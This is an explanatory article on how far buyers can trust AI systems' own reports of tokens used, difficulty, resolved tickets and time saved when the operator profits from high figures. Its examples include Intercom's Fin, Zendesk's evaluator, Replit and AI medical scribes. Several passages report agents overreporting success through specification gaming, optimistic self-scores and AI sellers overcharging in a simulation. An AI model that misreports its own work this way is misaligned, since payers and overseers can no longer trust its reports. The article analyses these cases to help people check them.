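# Trusting AI self-reports when the operator profits from the number

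## What is an AI self-report, and who gains when it is high?

An AI self-report is a number or claim that an AI system produces about its own work, such as how much it did, how hard the job was, whether it succeeded or how likely its answer is to be right. Companies use these figures to bill customers and compare products, and sometimes to argue that a system is safe enough to release. But the company running the system often benefits more from one result than another, and it may also be the only party able to check the figure.

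Suppose a small furniture importer hires an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, to match a year of supplier bills against bank payments. This (invented) invoice arrives:

| Line | Entry | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 1,400,000 | $14 |
| Difficulty | level 4 of 5 | $40 |
| Resolved | yes | $60 |
| Time saved | 6 hours | none |

The last line costs nothing, but the importer will look at it when the contract comes up for renewal.

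The *model* is the trained system that reads the bills and writes the matches. The *developer* is the company that trained it. The *operator* is the company that deploys it, in this case a bookkeeping-software firm that writes the model's instructions (the prompt), decides what "resolved" means and sets the prices. The *payer* is whoever pays or makes decisions based on the numbers. Here that is the importer, but in other cases it might be an insurer or a regulator. A developer that sells its own agent directly is also the operator.

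Economists often treat a model and the company behind it as a single actor. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, assume that an AI agent maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They concede that this partly conflates agents with their providers, but argue that a provider may build its own trade-off into the agent, or the agent may learn it in training. The assumption is reasonable for predicting behavior but less useful for deciding what to do about a bad invoice, because the company and the model require different remedies. A court can fine only the company, and a developer who retrains the model doesn't change how its customer's sales department behaves.

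### How a payer could check each line

Tokens are the chunks of text, whole words or pieces of words, that a model reads and writes. They are easy to count, but a user who is billed by the token can't verify the count from the text alone, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, imagine a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the operator reports "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charges for four. The user sees the same word either way. Outside auditors are not much better placed. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that companies hide the model and its execution for commercial and privacy reasons, so auditors can only check a company's reports against one another.

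An AI agent's reports of how difficult a job was and whether it was "resolved" are judgments. A second bookkeeper could redo the matching and grade it against a written standard, but people may disagree about what the standard should be. For example, the job could count as resolved when every payment has a match or when the importer stops writing in. The definition increasingly affects what customers pay, because several prominent AI providers now promote pricing by outcome.

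The six hours are the time the job would have taken without AI minus the time it took with it. Nobody observed how long the job would have taken without AI. Measuring that would require giving similar jobs to people working without the agent, preferably assigning the jobs at random.

Operators seldom do that for each customer, and use a formula instead. Microsoft publishes the one behind "Copilot assisted hours", a figure on the manager dashboard for its Copilot office assistant. According to Microsoft's *How we measure the value of AI at work*, a summary of an hour-long meeting counts as one assisted hour, and a file search counts as six minutes because Copilot users retrieved information that much faster in the company's research. Six assisted hours could therefore mean six summarized meetings or sixty searches. The dashboard then multiplies the hours by an hourly wage, $72 by default,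 so six hours become $432. The formula doesn't account for whether the employee would otherwise have attended the meeting.

Microsoft does describe the hours as "assisted" rather than saved, and it calls the total a general estimate. In the guide to a related report, it also warns that Copilot is probably not the only cause of any change in working habits after employees adopt it. But it encourages managers to try to raise their number, and a manager who approved the purchase has her own reasons to want a high one.

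Some agents add a forecast, such as "90 percent confident that these matches are correct". The payer cannot judge that figure from a single job, because a 90 percent forecast allows for failure. The payer has to collect a hundred answers given with 90 percent confidence and check whether about ninety were right.

### Random error, bias and inflation

In a hypothetical example, someone times five jobs and finds that each saves four hours. System A reports savings of 2, 6, 3, 5 and 4 hours, while System B reports 5 hours every time.

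If *r* is the reported value and *t* is the true value, bias is the average of *r* − *t* over many jobs, and random error is the scatter that remains after subtracting the bias. System A has errors of −2, +2, −1, +1 and 0, which average zero, so it has scatter but no bias. System B has a bias of one hour and no scatter.

B is more accurate on individual jobs, with an error of one hour compared with A's average of 1.2 hours. But if the operator charges $50 per hour saved, A's five reports add up to the correct $1,000 and B's to $1,250. Over a thousand such jobs, A's errors mostly cancel if they are independent, so its total is typically off by about 45 hours in either direction, while B's total is a thousand hours too high. A payer who compares only the average error per job will therefore choose B and overpay.

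Inflation is bias in the direction that benefits the operator. System B inflates if the operator charges by the hour saved. Had it reported three hours each time, it would have been just as biased, but the operator would have earned less. Some errors are accidental and work against the operator. Microsoft disclosed that a fault had understated Copilot assisted hours from September 6 to November 3, 2025, which made its own product look less useful than its formula implied.

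### The mechanic's bill

The problem is much older than AI. A car mechanic who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts with the everyday advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in your trunk. The old part proves that he replaced something, and a person who knows cars can see whether it was broken. Without it, the owner knows only that the car runs again. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it she needed or received.

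The mechanic's position also involves moral hazard: one party can take actions that the other cannot observe, and can profit from them at the other's expense. Moral hazard describes the situation and not the character of the person in it, so an honest mechanic faces it too. For the Damascus example, the model of Artola Velasco and colleagues reduces, in its simplest form, to one line:

profit = (price per token × tokens reported) − (cost per token × tokens generated)

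Reporting more tokens raises the first term and does not change the second. The customer gets the same text either way, so they can't detect the overreporting from what they receive.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a car's leaking cooler to distinguish three ways a repair can go wrong. Replacing a gasket when the car needs a new cooler is undertreatment, and the leak comes back. Fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough is overtreatment, and fitting a gasket but billing for a cooler is overcharging. The importer's operator has the same options. It could give a hard reconciliation to a cheap model, run an expensive model for hours on an easy one, or do the easy job quickly and print "level 4".

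Which of these to expect depends on what the payer can see. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reason that a customer who can verify only that the car runs should expect overcharging, because the mechanic can bill whatever he likes and installing an unneeded cooler would only cost him money. If she can inspect the parts, he can no longer bill for a cooler he didn't install, so he profits by installing one she doesn't need. Taxi rides fit this pattern, since passengers can watch a meter more easily than they can judge a route. In one field study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour, while 11 percent charged more than the distance driven justified.

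A trustworthy token count would therefore solve only part of the importer's problem, because the operator could still have the model write more than the job needs. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect charges per token to encourage wordiness, and flat subscriptions to encourage lower quality at lower cost. As preliminary evidence for their broader model, in which an agent maximizes payment minus cost, they point to a drop in the performance of the programming agent Claude Code on complex tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort to the middle of the range. These changes were meant to save tokens and time, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that they also raised the provider's profit. The case involves hidden effort rather than a false report, but it shows that a setting most customers never look at can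 change what they get for their money.

Hours are especially easy to pad. Researchers took computers to Austrian repair shops and told some shops that an insurer would cover the cost. With insurance, the average bill rose by more than 80 percent, from about €70. Some shops replaced parts unnecessarily, but most of the increase was labor. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) reports that the extra working time averaged half an hour and accounted for 70 percent of the price difference. When the researchers later asked why, shop employees mostly said that an insured customer would not care about the price.

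### When a low number pays

Inflating a result can mean lowering a number, such as a failure rate. California requires periodic emission inspections, and the private garages that carry them out failed too few cars, even though they also sell repairs and could profit from failing more. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) compares their results with those of state officials who tested randomly chosen cars at the roadside. After allowing for differences between the vehicles, it finds that private inspectors cut the share that failed from about 40 percent to about 20 percent.

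Garages were lenient because they wanted repeat business. Drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them, and Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue. The leniency disappeared when new-car dealers inspected late-model cars whose repairs were covered by warranty, since drivers had little to fear from failing and dealers gained little by passing them.

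A developer estimating the danger of its own model is in the same position as the garage, since a low estimate clears the way for release. A risk estimate that is systematically too low counts as inflation here, even though the number is smaller. Low figures can also bring in work. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which an opportunistic expert can prescribe a cheap fix for a serious fault as a "hook", knowing that the customer will probably return for the expensive one because finding somebody new is more trouble. An operator could similarly quote a low difficulty level, such as 2, to get the job, then charge for the second attempt.

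### Where a wrong number comes from

If the importer's job actually saved four hours but the invoice lists six, the discrepancy could have arisen in four ways. Only the last requires anybody to lie, and none requires the model to have a motive.

The model may have been wrong. It has never timed a bookkeeper, and it bases its estimate on patterns in its training data. Such errors can be biased in one direction even when no customer is involved. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) compares the scores that two coding agents reported for their own work with the scores they earned. The two sets of scores agreed closely on one task, but the reported scores were optimistic on the other. The comparison is descriptive, and some runs used a different internal measure, but it illustrates that a flattering number is not proof of a commercial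 motive. If the bias is stable, the payer can measure and subtract it.

Training can also teach a model to overreport success. Developers shape a model by rewarding outputs that score well, so if graders score "done" above "I could not finish this", the model will claim success more often, whether or not it succeeded. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reduces this to an agent that reports success (1) or failure (0) and receives a bonus for reporting success. If nobody verifies the outcome, reporting 1 always maximizes the agent's payment, however small the bonus. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of a goal without achieving the goal. The operator may not know it is happening, and a lasting fix has to come from the developer, who can change what training rewards.

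The operator's choices of prompt, definition and method also affect the number. In the simulated market of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI sellers overcharged or stayed honest depending on the objective they were given. Changing a definition can have as much effect, even if the model stays the same. In May 2025, Microsoft told customers in its *Copilot Dashboard* (2025) notice that assisted hours would start to include meetings whose automatic recap an employee had opened. The totals would rise, "including for prior months", although nobody had worked any faster in those months. (An updated notice moved the general release to December.) Microsoft announced the change openly, and there is a fair case for counting recaps because people do use them. But the seller set the definition, and the new one gave a higher number. A payer who wants protection from this has to fix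 the definition in the contract before the work begins.

Finally, the operator may know that the figure is four and report six. This is ordinary fraud, and the usual remedy is a penalty. Someone still has to prove it, though, and for a token count that requires evidence the provider does not control, which Hoque and colleagues call for.

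## Which bills already depend on an AI's own account of its work?

Sellers most often try charging for results in customer support. Luis A. (2026) explains in *OpenAI cambia las reglas* that support desks already mark each case as solved, escalated or pending, so success is easier to count there than in programming or creative work. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18 percent six months earlier.

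Suppose the furniture importer puts a support agent on its website. A man writes that his table arrived without legs. The agent tells him to look in the second box, and he never writes again. He may have found the legs, or given up and bought a table elsewhere. Whether the importer owes 99 cents depends on how the agent's seller interprets his silence.

### Fin: silence counts as success

Fin is a support agent that answers customers by chat, email and phone. The company that makes it was called Intercom and has since renamed itself after the product, but its help pages still use the old name, which makes it easier to tell the company from the agent. When Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would buy the company for about $3.6 billion, it noted that Fin runs on the company's own model, Apex. Intercom is therefore both developer and operator. It also writes the rules for what counts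 as an outcome, which Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, lists with their prices:

| What Fin did | Charge |
|---|---|
| Answered, and the customer asked for no further help (a resolution) | $0.99 |
| Completed a procedure that the business designed to end in a handoff | $0.99 |
| Decided that a sales prospect does not meet the business's criteria | $0.99 |
| Decided that a prospect does meet them, and routed the prospect onward | $9.99 |

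Intercom charges for its AI agent, Fin, at most once per conversation. A customer can confirm a resolution by writing something like "that helped". If the customer writes nothing, Intercom assumes that Fin solved the problem. For businesses that run Fin on another vendor's help desk, the terms set the wait at 24 hours after Fin's last answer. A business therefore pays when a customer stops replying, whether or not the problem was solved.

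Sher acknowledges that Intercom charges for a customer who reads Fin's answer, gets frustrated and leaves. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and transfers the customer to a person, so Intercom's own model partly determines whether Intercom gets paid.

Other rules favor the business. A greeting doesn't count as an answer, and Intercom charges nothing if Fin's last message was a question that the customer ignored. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom cancels the charge.

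The importer still pays if one of its employees joins the conversation after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help. Sher also states that Intercom never bills when a customer explicitly asks for a person, but then gives an exception. If a business has Fin collect information before handing the customer over, and the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. The test for phone calls is looser. According to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, a call counts as resolved if the caller asks a question and gets at least one answer from Fin before the call ends.

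Until March 12, 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions. Since then, it has also charged $0.99 when Fin hands a customer to a human as part of a procedure the business set up. Handoffs because Fin couldn't help remain free. Intercom argues that collecting the details and passing them to the right team is what the business asked for. That is reasonable, but it means a handoff to a human costs the business $0.99 or nothing, depending on which setting triggered it.

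The incentive is clearest in Intercom's prices for Fin's sales work. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the criteria, ten times what it charges when Fin decides the prospect doesn't. This doesn't show that Fin is biased toward approving prospects. The business using Fin writes the criteria, and its salespeople will notice if many of their meetings are with hopeless leads. They are less likely to notice a mistake when Fin sends a prospect to a self-service sign-up, for which Intercom also charges $9.99.

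The importer can use Fin's dashboard to read the conversations that led to a charge, whereas a buyer of tokens has only the seller's count. But it can't learn from a transcript whether the man found his table legs. It can also check the arithmetic. In an example from Fin's terms for other help desks, a business pays $49 a month for 50 resolutions and $0.99 for each of 50 more. The terms give the total as $99.50 instead of $98.50. This is presumably a typo, and anyone can catch it because the example includes both the price and the count.

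### What businesses found when they counted

Some businesses have compared Fin's count with their own and posted the results on Intercom's forum. These are anecdotes, and people with a grievance are more likely to post.

bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, went through four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged that it hadn't solved nine of the 16. That leaves seven, for a true resolution rate of 17.5 percent instead of 40. (The post gives 12.5 percent, apparently a slip.) At $0.99 each, 16 charges come to $15.84, or $2.26 for every ticket that Fin really solved.

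By then bosbeest thought the billing question was settled, because Intercom had announced at an event six days earlier that it wouldn't charge when an employee replied after Fin. Intercom's staff answered in the thread that the announcement was wrong. The charge depends on whether the customer asks for more help, and an employee's reply doesn't change that. When bosbeest pointed out that the promise had been on a huge slide next to the chief product officer, Intercom apologized but kept the rule.

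In a later thread started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a business with about 2,000 conversations a month gave a more favorable report. It had audited Fin's resolutions a few times and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the customer didn't follow or didn't like. The two businesses may differ in what their customers ask and in how they set Fin up, so neither count is strong evidence about Fin in general.

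evidueMaker, who was considering building an auditing product and said so, had asked about something else. Intercom cancels a charge when the customer returns to the same conversation. If the man with the table phones three days later, or sends an email, that is a new conversation and the charge stands. Another participant explained how to find such cases:

1. Export the conversations that Fin resolved, with each customer's email address and the time.
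2. Export the contacts from the phone system and every other channel.
3. Match the two lists by customer, and flag anyone who got in touch elsewhere within 72 hours, then within seven days.
4. Read a sample of the flagged cases, since some customers will have a new problem.

This reference check compares the self-report with a measurement the operator does not control. It takes some work, but the business already has the records.

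Agents that act on a customer's account need a different check, because a customer who reads that his refund is on its way will probably leave satisfied whether or not the agent issued it. A third participant suggested comparing such conversations with the payment records and flagging those where the agent promised a refund but no money moved. This comparison can give the business a definite answer, which it can't get for advice about table legs.

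A business can also recount the bill itself. In the discussion under an older post by bosbeest, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025), one participant described a check that takes about 15 minutes. The business exports a month of conversations plus a week on either side, counts the "resolved" ones in which an employee replied after Fin, and checks that Intercom deducted those where the customer came back. (This participant had also built a tool for the job.)

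### Zendesk: a second model reads the conversation

Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, waits longer than Intercom and then has an AI check the result. Under its current rule, in effect since May 18, 2026, a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. The business pays for resolutions that pass this check, which Zendesk calls "verified," but not for the rest, which it calls "contained." A verified resolution costs $1.50 if the business commits in advance and $2 otherwise, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*.

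The evaluation can catch an answer that missed the point, but the evaluator gets only the text, so it has no more information than the agent did about what was in the second box.

Zendesk's new rule is stricter than the old one. Previously, the AI evaluation had to confirm only that the reply was relevant, and a relevant reply can still be useless. Some automatic email replies counted without any evaluation if the customer opened a suggested help article and nobody replied for 72 hours.

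Slow staff replies can make the AI seem to solve more tickets, as one business explained in a feedback thread that James (2024) opened for Zendesk, *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* The business described a customer who writes at 6:30 on a Thursday morning and opens the suggested article, which doesn't help. It is peak season, so an employee doesn't answer until Monday at ten. By then, 72 hours have passed and the system has credited the AI with solving the ticket. The business tested about 100 tickets and found that about 30 percent hadn't been solved automatically.

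Zendesk replied that more than 90 percent of tickets are resolved within 72 hours, and that it had expected the click and the silence together to rule out false positives. It later said a team was studying whether to add an AI evaluation to these replies. In May 2026 it stopped charging for a related kind of automatic reply, which is sent after software sorts the incoming request by topic.

Businesses can now see more of what they pay for. In May 2026, Zendesk added a table of the tickets it counts, with the type of automation and the time for each (Zendesk, 2026). Businesses can also see which category a conversation fell into and why. But Zendesk's guide to the new pricing describes one dashboard that lists individual tickets without prices and another that shows total spending by category without tickets.

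Seeing the evaluator's reasons is still different from checking them independently. Info-Tech Research Group's *Zendesk bets on AI that solves not just deflects* argues that the claim of verified resolutions can't be verified without something like Quality Score, a forthcoming tool that reviews every conversation. But Quality Score is also a Zendesk product, so a business relying on it would be comparing one Zendesk evaluation with another.

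The May 2026 change also affected a number that doesn't appear on the bill. Zendesk reports an automated resolution rate, the share of conversations that the AI resolved. This used to include only verified resolutions. As Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains, it now includes contained ones as well:

old rate = verified ÷ all conversations

new rate = (verified + contained) ÷ all conversations

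If a business has 1,000 conversations, of which 450 are verified and 150 contained, the new definitions raise its rate from 45 to 60 percent, while its bill stays at 450 resolutions. Zendesk told businesses to expect an increase and recalculated up to two years of past conversations under the same definitions, so the historical rates rise too and the chart shows no sudden jump. A manager deciding whether to renew will probably look at the rate, which now includes some conversations that failed Zendesk's own verification.

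In November 2026 Zendesk introduced a plan called Unlimited, still in early access, that drops the fee for each employee who uses the software. Prices start at $0.99 for a resolved customer issue and $0.15 for a back-office task. Zendesk charges for an issue whether AI, a human or both resolved it, so it has less reason to credit the AI with an employee's work. It still has a reason to call the issue resolved, and it evaluates the quality and completeness of each outcome itself.

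### Who pays for failure, and who defines it

The best argument for outcome pricing is that the seller pays when the product fails. Rike and Buchanan report that when Intercom set its price at $0.99, it expected each resolution to cost $1.21. It lost money at first and earned a healthy margin only later, which gave it good reason to improve its agent. According to Luis A., Salesforce initially charged $2 per 24-hour conversation with its agent, Agentforce. That charge is easy to verify, but the buyer owed it whether or not the agent solved anything.

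The argument against is that the seller also defines success. Let *p* be the price of a counted resolution and *c* the average cost of handling a conversation. If the agent truly solves a share *s* of conversations, and the seller counts a further share *f* that the agent didn't solve, then:

profit per conversation = *p* × (*s* + *f*) − *c*

With 10,000 conversations a month and a price *p* of $0.99 per resolution, the seller earns an extra $99 from a one-point rise in either *s*, the percentage of conversations actually solved, or *f*, the percentage billed but not solved. Raising *s* requires a better agent, but raising *f* may take only a shorter waiting period, a more lenient evaluator or a less visible button for reaching a human. The buyer pays *p* × (*s* + *f*) ÷ *s* for each problem actually solved, which is how bosbeest's 99 cents became $2.26.

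The formula covers a single month. Over a longer period, a business may cancel if its customers keep coming back angry, and Zendesk tightened its rule less than two years after it began charging this way. So *f* can't grow without limit, at least where buyers can measure it. The list of counted tickets lets them do that, which makes it worth more to a buyer than a few cents off the price.

### OpenAI and results that are harder to count

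In August 2026 The Information reported, in *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, that OpenAI had also begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026). According to a September investor note, 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed that the company is testing prices based on business results. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, had predicted in July that corporate customers would turn to outcome-based pricing within 12 months, as Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*. Taylor also co-founded Sierra, an AI agent company that already charges this way.

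Nobody outside these deals knows who decides that a task is complete. OpenAI hasn't published its prices or criteria. Luis A. thinks it probably negotiates a definition of success with each customer. That would be an advantage over Fin's standard terms, since a large bank can insist on its own test, while a furniture importer usually has to accept the definition on the help page.

Salesforce wants to charge for results further removed from the agent's work. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, says early outcome pricing meant asking for $2 because the agent made a certain number of phone calls. He would rather ask for $2 because it earned the customer $20 or $40. Calls are easy to count, but measuring extra revenue requires an estimate of what the business would have sold without the agent. 机器之心 gives the example of a company whose sales rise 20 percent in its first three months with AI. The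 agent may have helped, but so may a new product, an advertising campaign or the season, so accurate sales figures aren't enough to work out the bill. A guarantee from Cognition, which sells coding agents, has the same problem. It offers up to $10 million in credits if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than the customer paid, so somebody has to put a value on the work.

### Replit: a meter instead of a judgment

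Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language requests. It used to charge a flat $0.25 for each checkpoint, a saved snapshot of the agent's work, so the bill depended on how often the agent saved. In mid-2025 it moved to "effort-based" pricing, which charges more for requests that take more work. Replit now makes one checkpoint per completed request, and a small bug fix typically costs less than a complete new feature.

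Replit measures "effort" by metering the work as the agent does it. Unlike the "level 4" on the importer's invoice, this measure doesn't rely on the agent's own rating of the job's difficulty. A model's habit of exaggerating difficulty would therefore not affect the bill.

In July 2025, soon after the change, a billing error led Replit to overcharge some users, and it issued refunds. Even an accurate meter measures effort, not value. Replit tells users that they pay only for the value they receive, but a bug will cost them more if the agent tries three wrong fixes first than if it fixes the bug at once. In its paid modes, Replit also charges for planning that changes no code.

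Users can see the cost of each checkpoint and set a hard limit on their spending. The limit protects them whether the meter is faulty or the agent is wasteful, and they don't have to find out which.

### Lawyers may not bill for time that AI saved

Unlike Microsoft, whose dashboard presents saved hours as a selling point, a law firm that bills by the hour loses income when AI makes its lawyers faster, so it has a reason to charge for the saved hours anyway. The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organization, said in its Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spent. If a lawyer takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the information it needs to draft a court filing, she may bill for those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft. The professional ethics committee of the State Bar of Texas reached the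 same conclusion in its Opinion 705 in February 2025. Both opinions are advisory, but they interpret the conduct rules that lawyers work under.

If a firm charges $400 an hour and AI cuts a contract review from five hours to one, the client owes $400 and the firm earns nothing for the four hours saved. Neither side has to estimate how long the job would have taken without AI.

The client still depends on the lawyer's own timesheet, and the Austrian repair shops showed how easily labor time can grow when the person paying isn't watching. The rule also gives firms a reason to switch to fixed fees, which let them profit from the time they save. The bar association warns in its opinion that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee for work that AI has made much faster. But to apply that warning, somebody has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and the firm usually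 has the records.

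## What happened to medical bills when AI began writing the notes?

US insurers usually pay doctors by the visit, and they pay more for a complicated visit than for a simple one. They judge how complicated a visit was mainly from the doctor's note. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that records the conversation with the patient and drafts the note. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from Congress's watchdog agency, the GAO, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or billing codes rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

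### How a note becomes a price

An office visit has a level from 1 to 5, which depends on how difficult the doctor's decisions were or how much time the visit took. Each level is worth a number of points, called relative value units, which convert into money. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) lists 1.30 points for the doctor's work in a short level 3 visit and 2.80 for a long level 5 visit. Many doctors' bonuses also depend on these points.

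Suppose a woman sees her doctor about her knee and mentions that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy, so he changes the dose. That evening he types two lines about the knee and bills the visit at level 3. An AI scribe would have recorded both problems and the new prescription, which could support level 4. The longer note would be better, and nobody would have lied. But if she had mentioned the tablets only in passing, and the scribe had written them up as a problem the doctor dealt with, the insurer would have received the same level 4 claim.

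For a hospital stay, the insurer pays a set amount based on the type of admission, and a secondary diagnosis such as anemia can move the patient into a higher-paying tier. Hospitals use another kind of AI for these bills, a coding tool that searches notes and lab results for diagnoses they can bill.

An AI scribe's note describes the doctor's work more than the scribe's. But the clinic or hospital that operates the scribe earns more when the note supports a higher billing level, and the payer wasn't at the visit. Vendors know this, and Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, quote one company's claim that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance". Earlier advertising had stressed saving doctors time.

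Notes written with AI can be shorter than those written without it. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with an AI scribe were 690 characters shorter after adjustment for the patients' condition. But billing depends on what a note contains, and a shorter note can still list more diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a cancer practice where the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 after the practice introduced AI scribes.

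### Six health systems and a rise that had already begun

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. It measures coding intensity as the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5, the two most complex and best-paid levels. Between 2018 and 2024, that share rose at all six systems, by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for returning ones, reaching 80 percent of new-patient visits at one system.

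It is hard to say how much of this the scribes caused, because the study has no comparison group of systems without them. The six systems introduced scribes at different times, but the study doesn't line up each system's billing with its own starting date. Much of the study period also came before the recent surge in adoption.

The billing rules also changed partway through, in 2021. Doctors previously had to document a detailed history and physical exam to justify a high level. The new rules put more weight on the decisions made or the time spent. The trend was also national. Trilliant had already found that a common level 4 code rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in physician offices between 2018 and 2023.

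Hospitals were already billing more stays at the highest severity before AI scribes became common. *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), from HCC Buddy, a trade site for medical coders, cites a federal inspector's finding on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. The number of stays billed at the highest severity rose by almost 20 percent from 2014 to 2019, while the average length of those stays fell.

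Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation for its results is that doctors used to bill too little and AI scribes now help them bill correctly. Its research chief, Allison Oakes, says in Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that hospitals and health systems are generally Trilliant's primary customers. She also says there is no hard evidence yet for this explanation or the competing one.

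### Anemia without transfusions

The most quoted estimate comes from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company on the insurers' side. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, partly owns the company, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, puts the extra spending at about $2.3 billion, made up of $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

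The press release links both amounts to "more aggressive, AI-enabled coding practices". Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* more cautiously states that the $663 million "may be tied to" AI coding tools, and links the larger amount only to more aggressive coding, which people can do without AI.

Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, describe the hospital analysis behind the campaign. They used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 to identify the 10 percent of hospitals where complex admissions had increased most. Complex admissions at those hospitals rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent of the total, compared with an increase of 4.2 percentage points at the rest.

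Wennberg and colleagues sorted the hospitals by how much their coding had grown, not by whether they used AI, so the first group was bound to show a large increase. More than half of that increase came before 2024, in years they treat as preceding significant adoption. The association does mention a hospital whose complexity rating rose by 6.7 percent after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent elsewhere in its state, but that is only one hospital.

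The more informative part of the study is a test of whether treatment rose along with diagnoses. A woman who loses a lot of blood in childbirth can develop anemia, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. Hospitals bill for transfusions, so they show up in claims. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where the share of mothers diagnosed with this anemia had grown by more than about 30 percent with hospitals where it hadn't:

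| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia diagnosed | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia diagnosed | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growing hospitals, diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by half. Those hospitals had started at about half the others' rate, so they may have been missing real cases. Missed cases could explain a rise to about 8 percent, but they explain a rise to 12 percent less well. Some of the remaining patients may have had mild anemia, which doctors can treat with iron, so they would not appear in a count of transfusions.

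One insurer audited records at a hospital system where this diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions in two years. Its reviewers found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. This is the best evidence in the study that some diagnoses were wrong. But the insurer picked an extreme example and used its own doctor, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals. The audit also doesn't establish that AI suggested the diagnoses.

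Sobel (2026), in a presentation for the Blue Cross insurer in Tennessee, reports that the same diagnosis rose from 4.6 to 7.1 percent of maternity admissions, while the share of diagnosed patients who got a transfusion fell from 8 to 6.5 percent. Transfusions per 1,000 admissions still rose, from 3.7 (8 percent of 46 diagnosed patients) to 4.6 (6.5 percent of 71), though more slowly than diagnoses. The slide's summary, "More diagnoses, fewer treatments", is therefore misleading.

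The insurers' cost estimates need similar care. Wennberg and colleagues estimated the cost of the change in coding by comparing what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the mix of complex and simple admissions had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. The difference includes the cost of any patients who really were sicker. The researchers estimate that coding without a matching increase in care accounts for about a fifth of a 9 percent rise in hospital costs per member, or just under two percentage points.

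*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the association published a newer figure, $942 million over two years, in September 2026. That figure covers the association's own member plans. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) relays a CNBC interview in which Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, said that "multiple factors contribute" and that AI tools were playing a role.

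### What a comparison group adds

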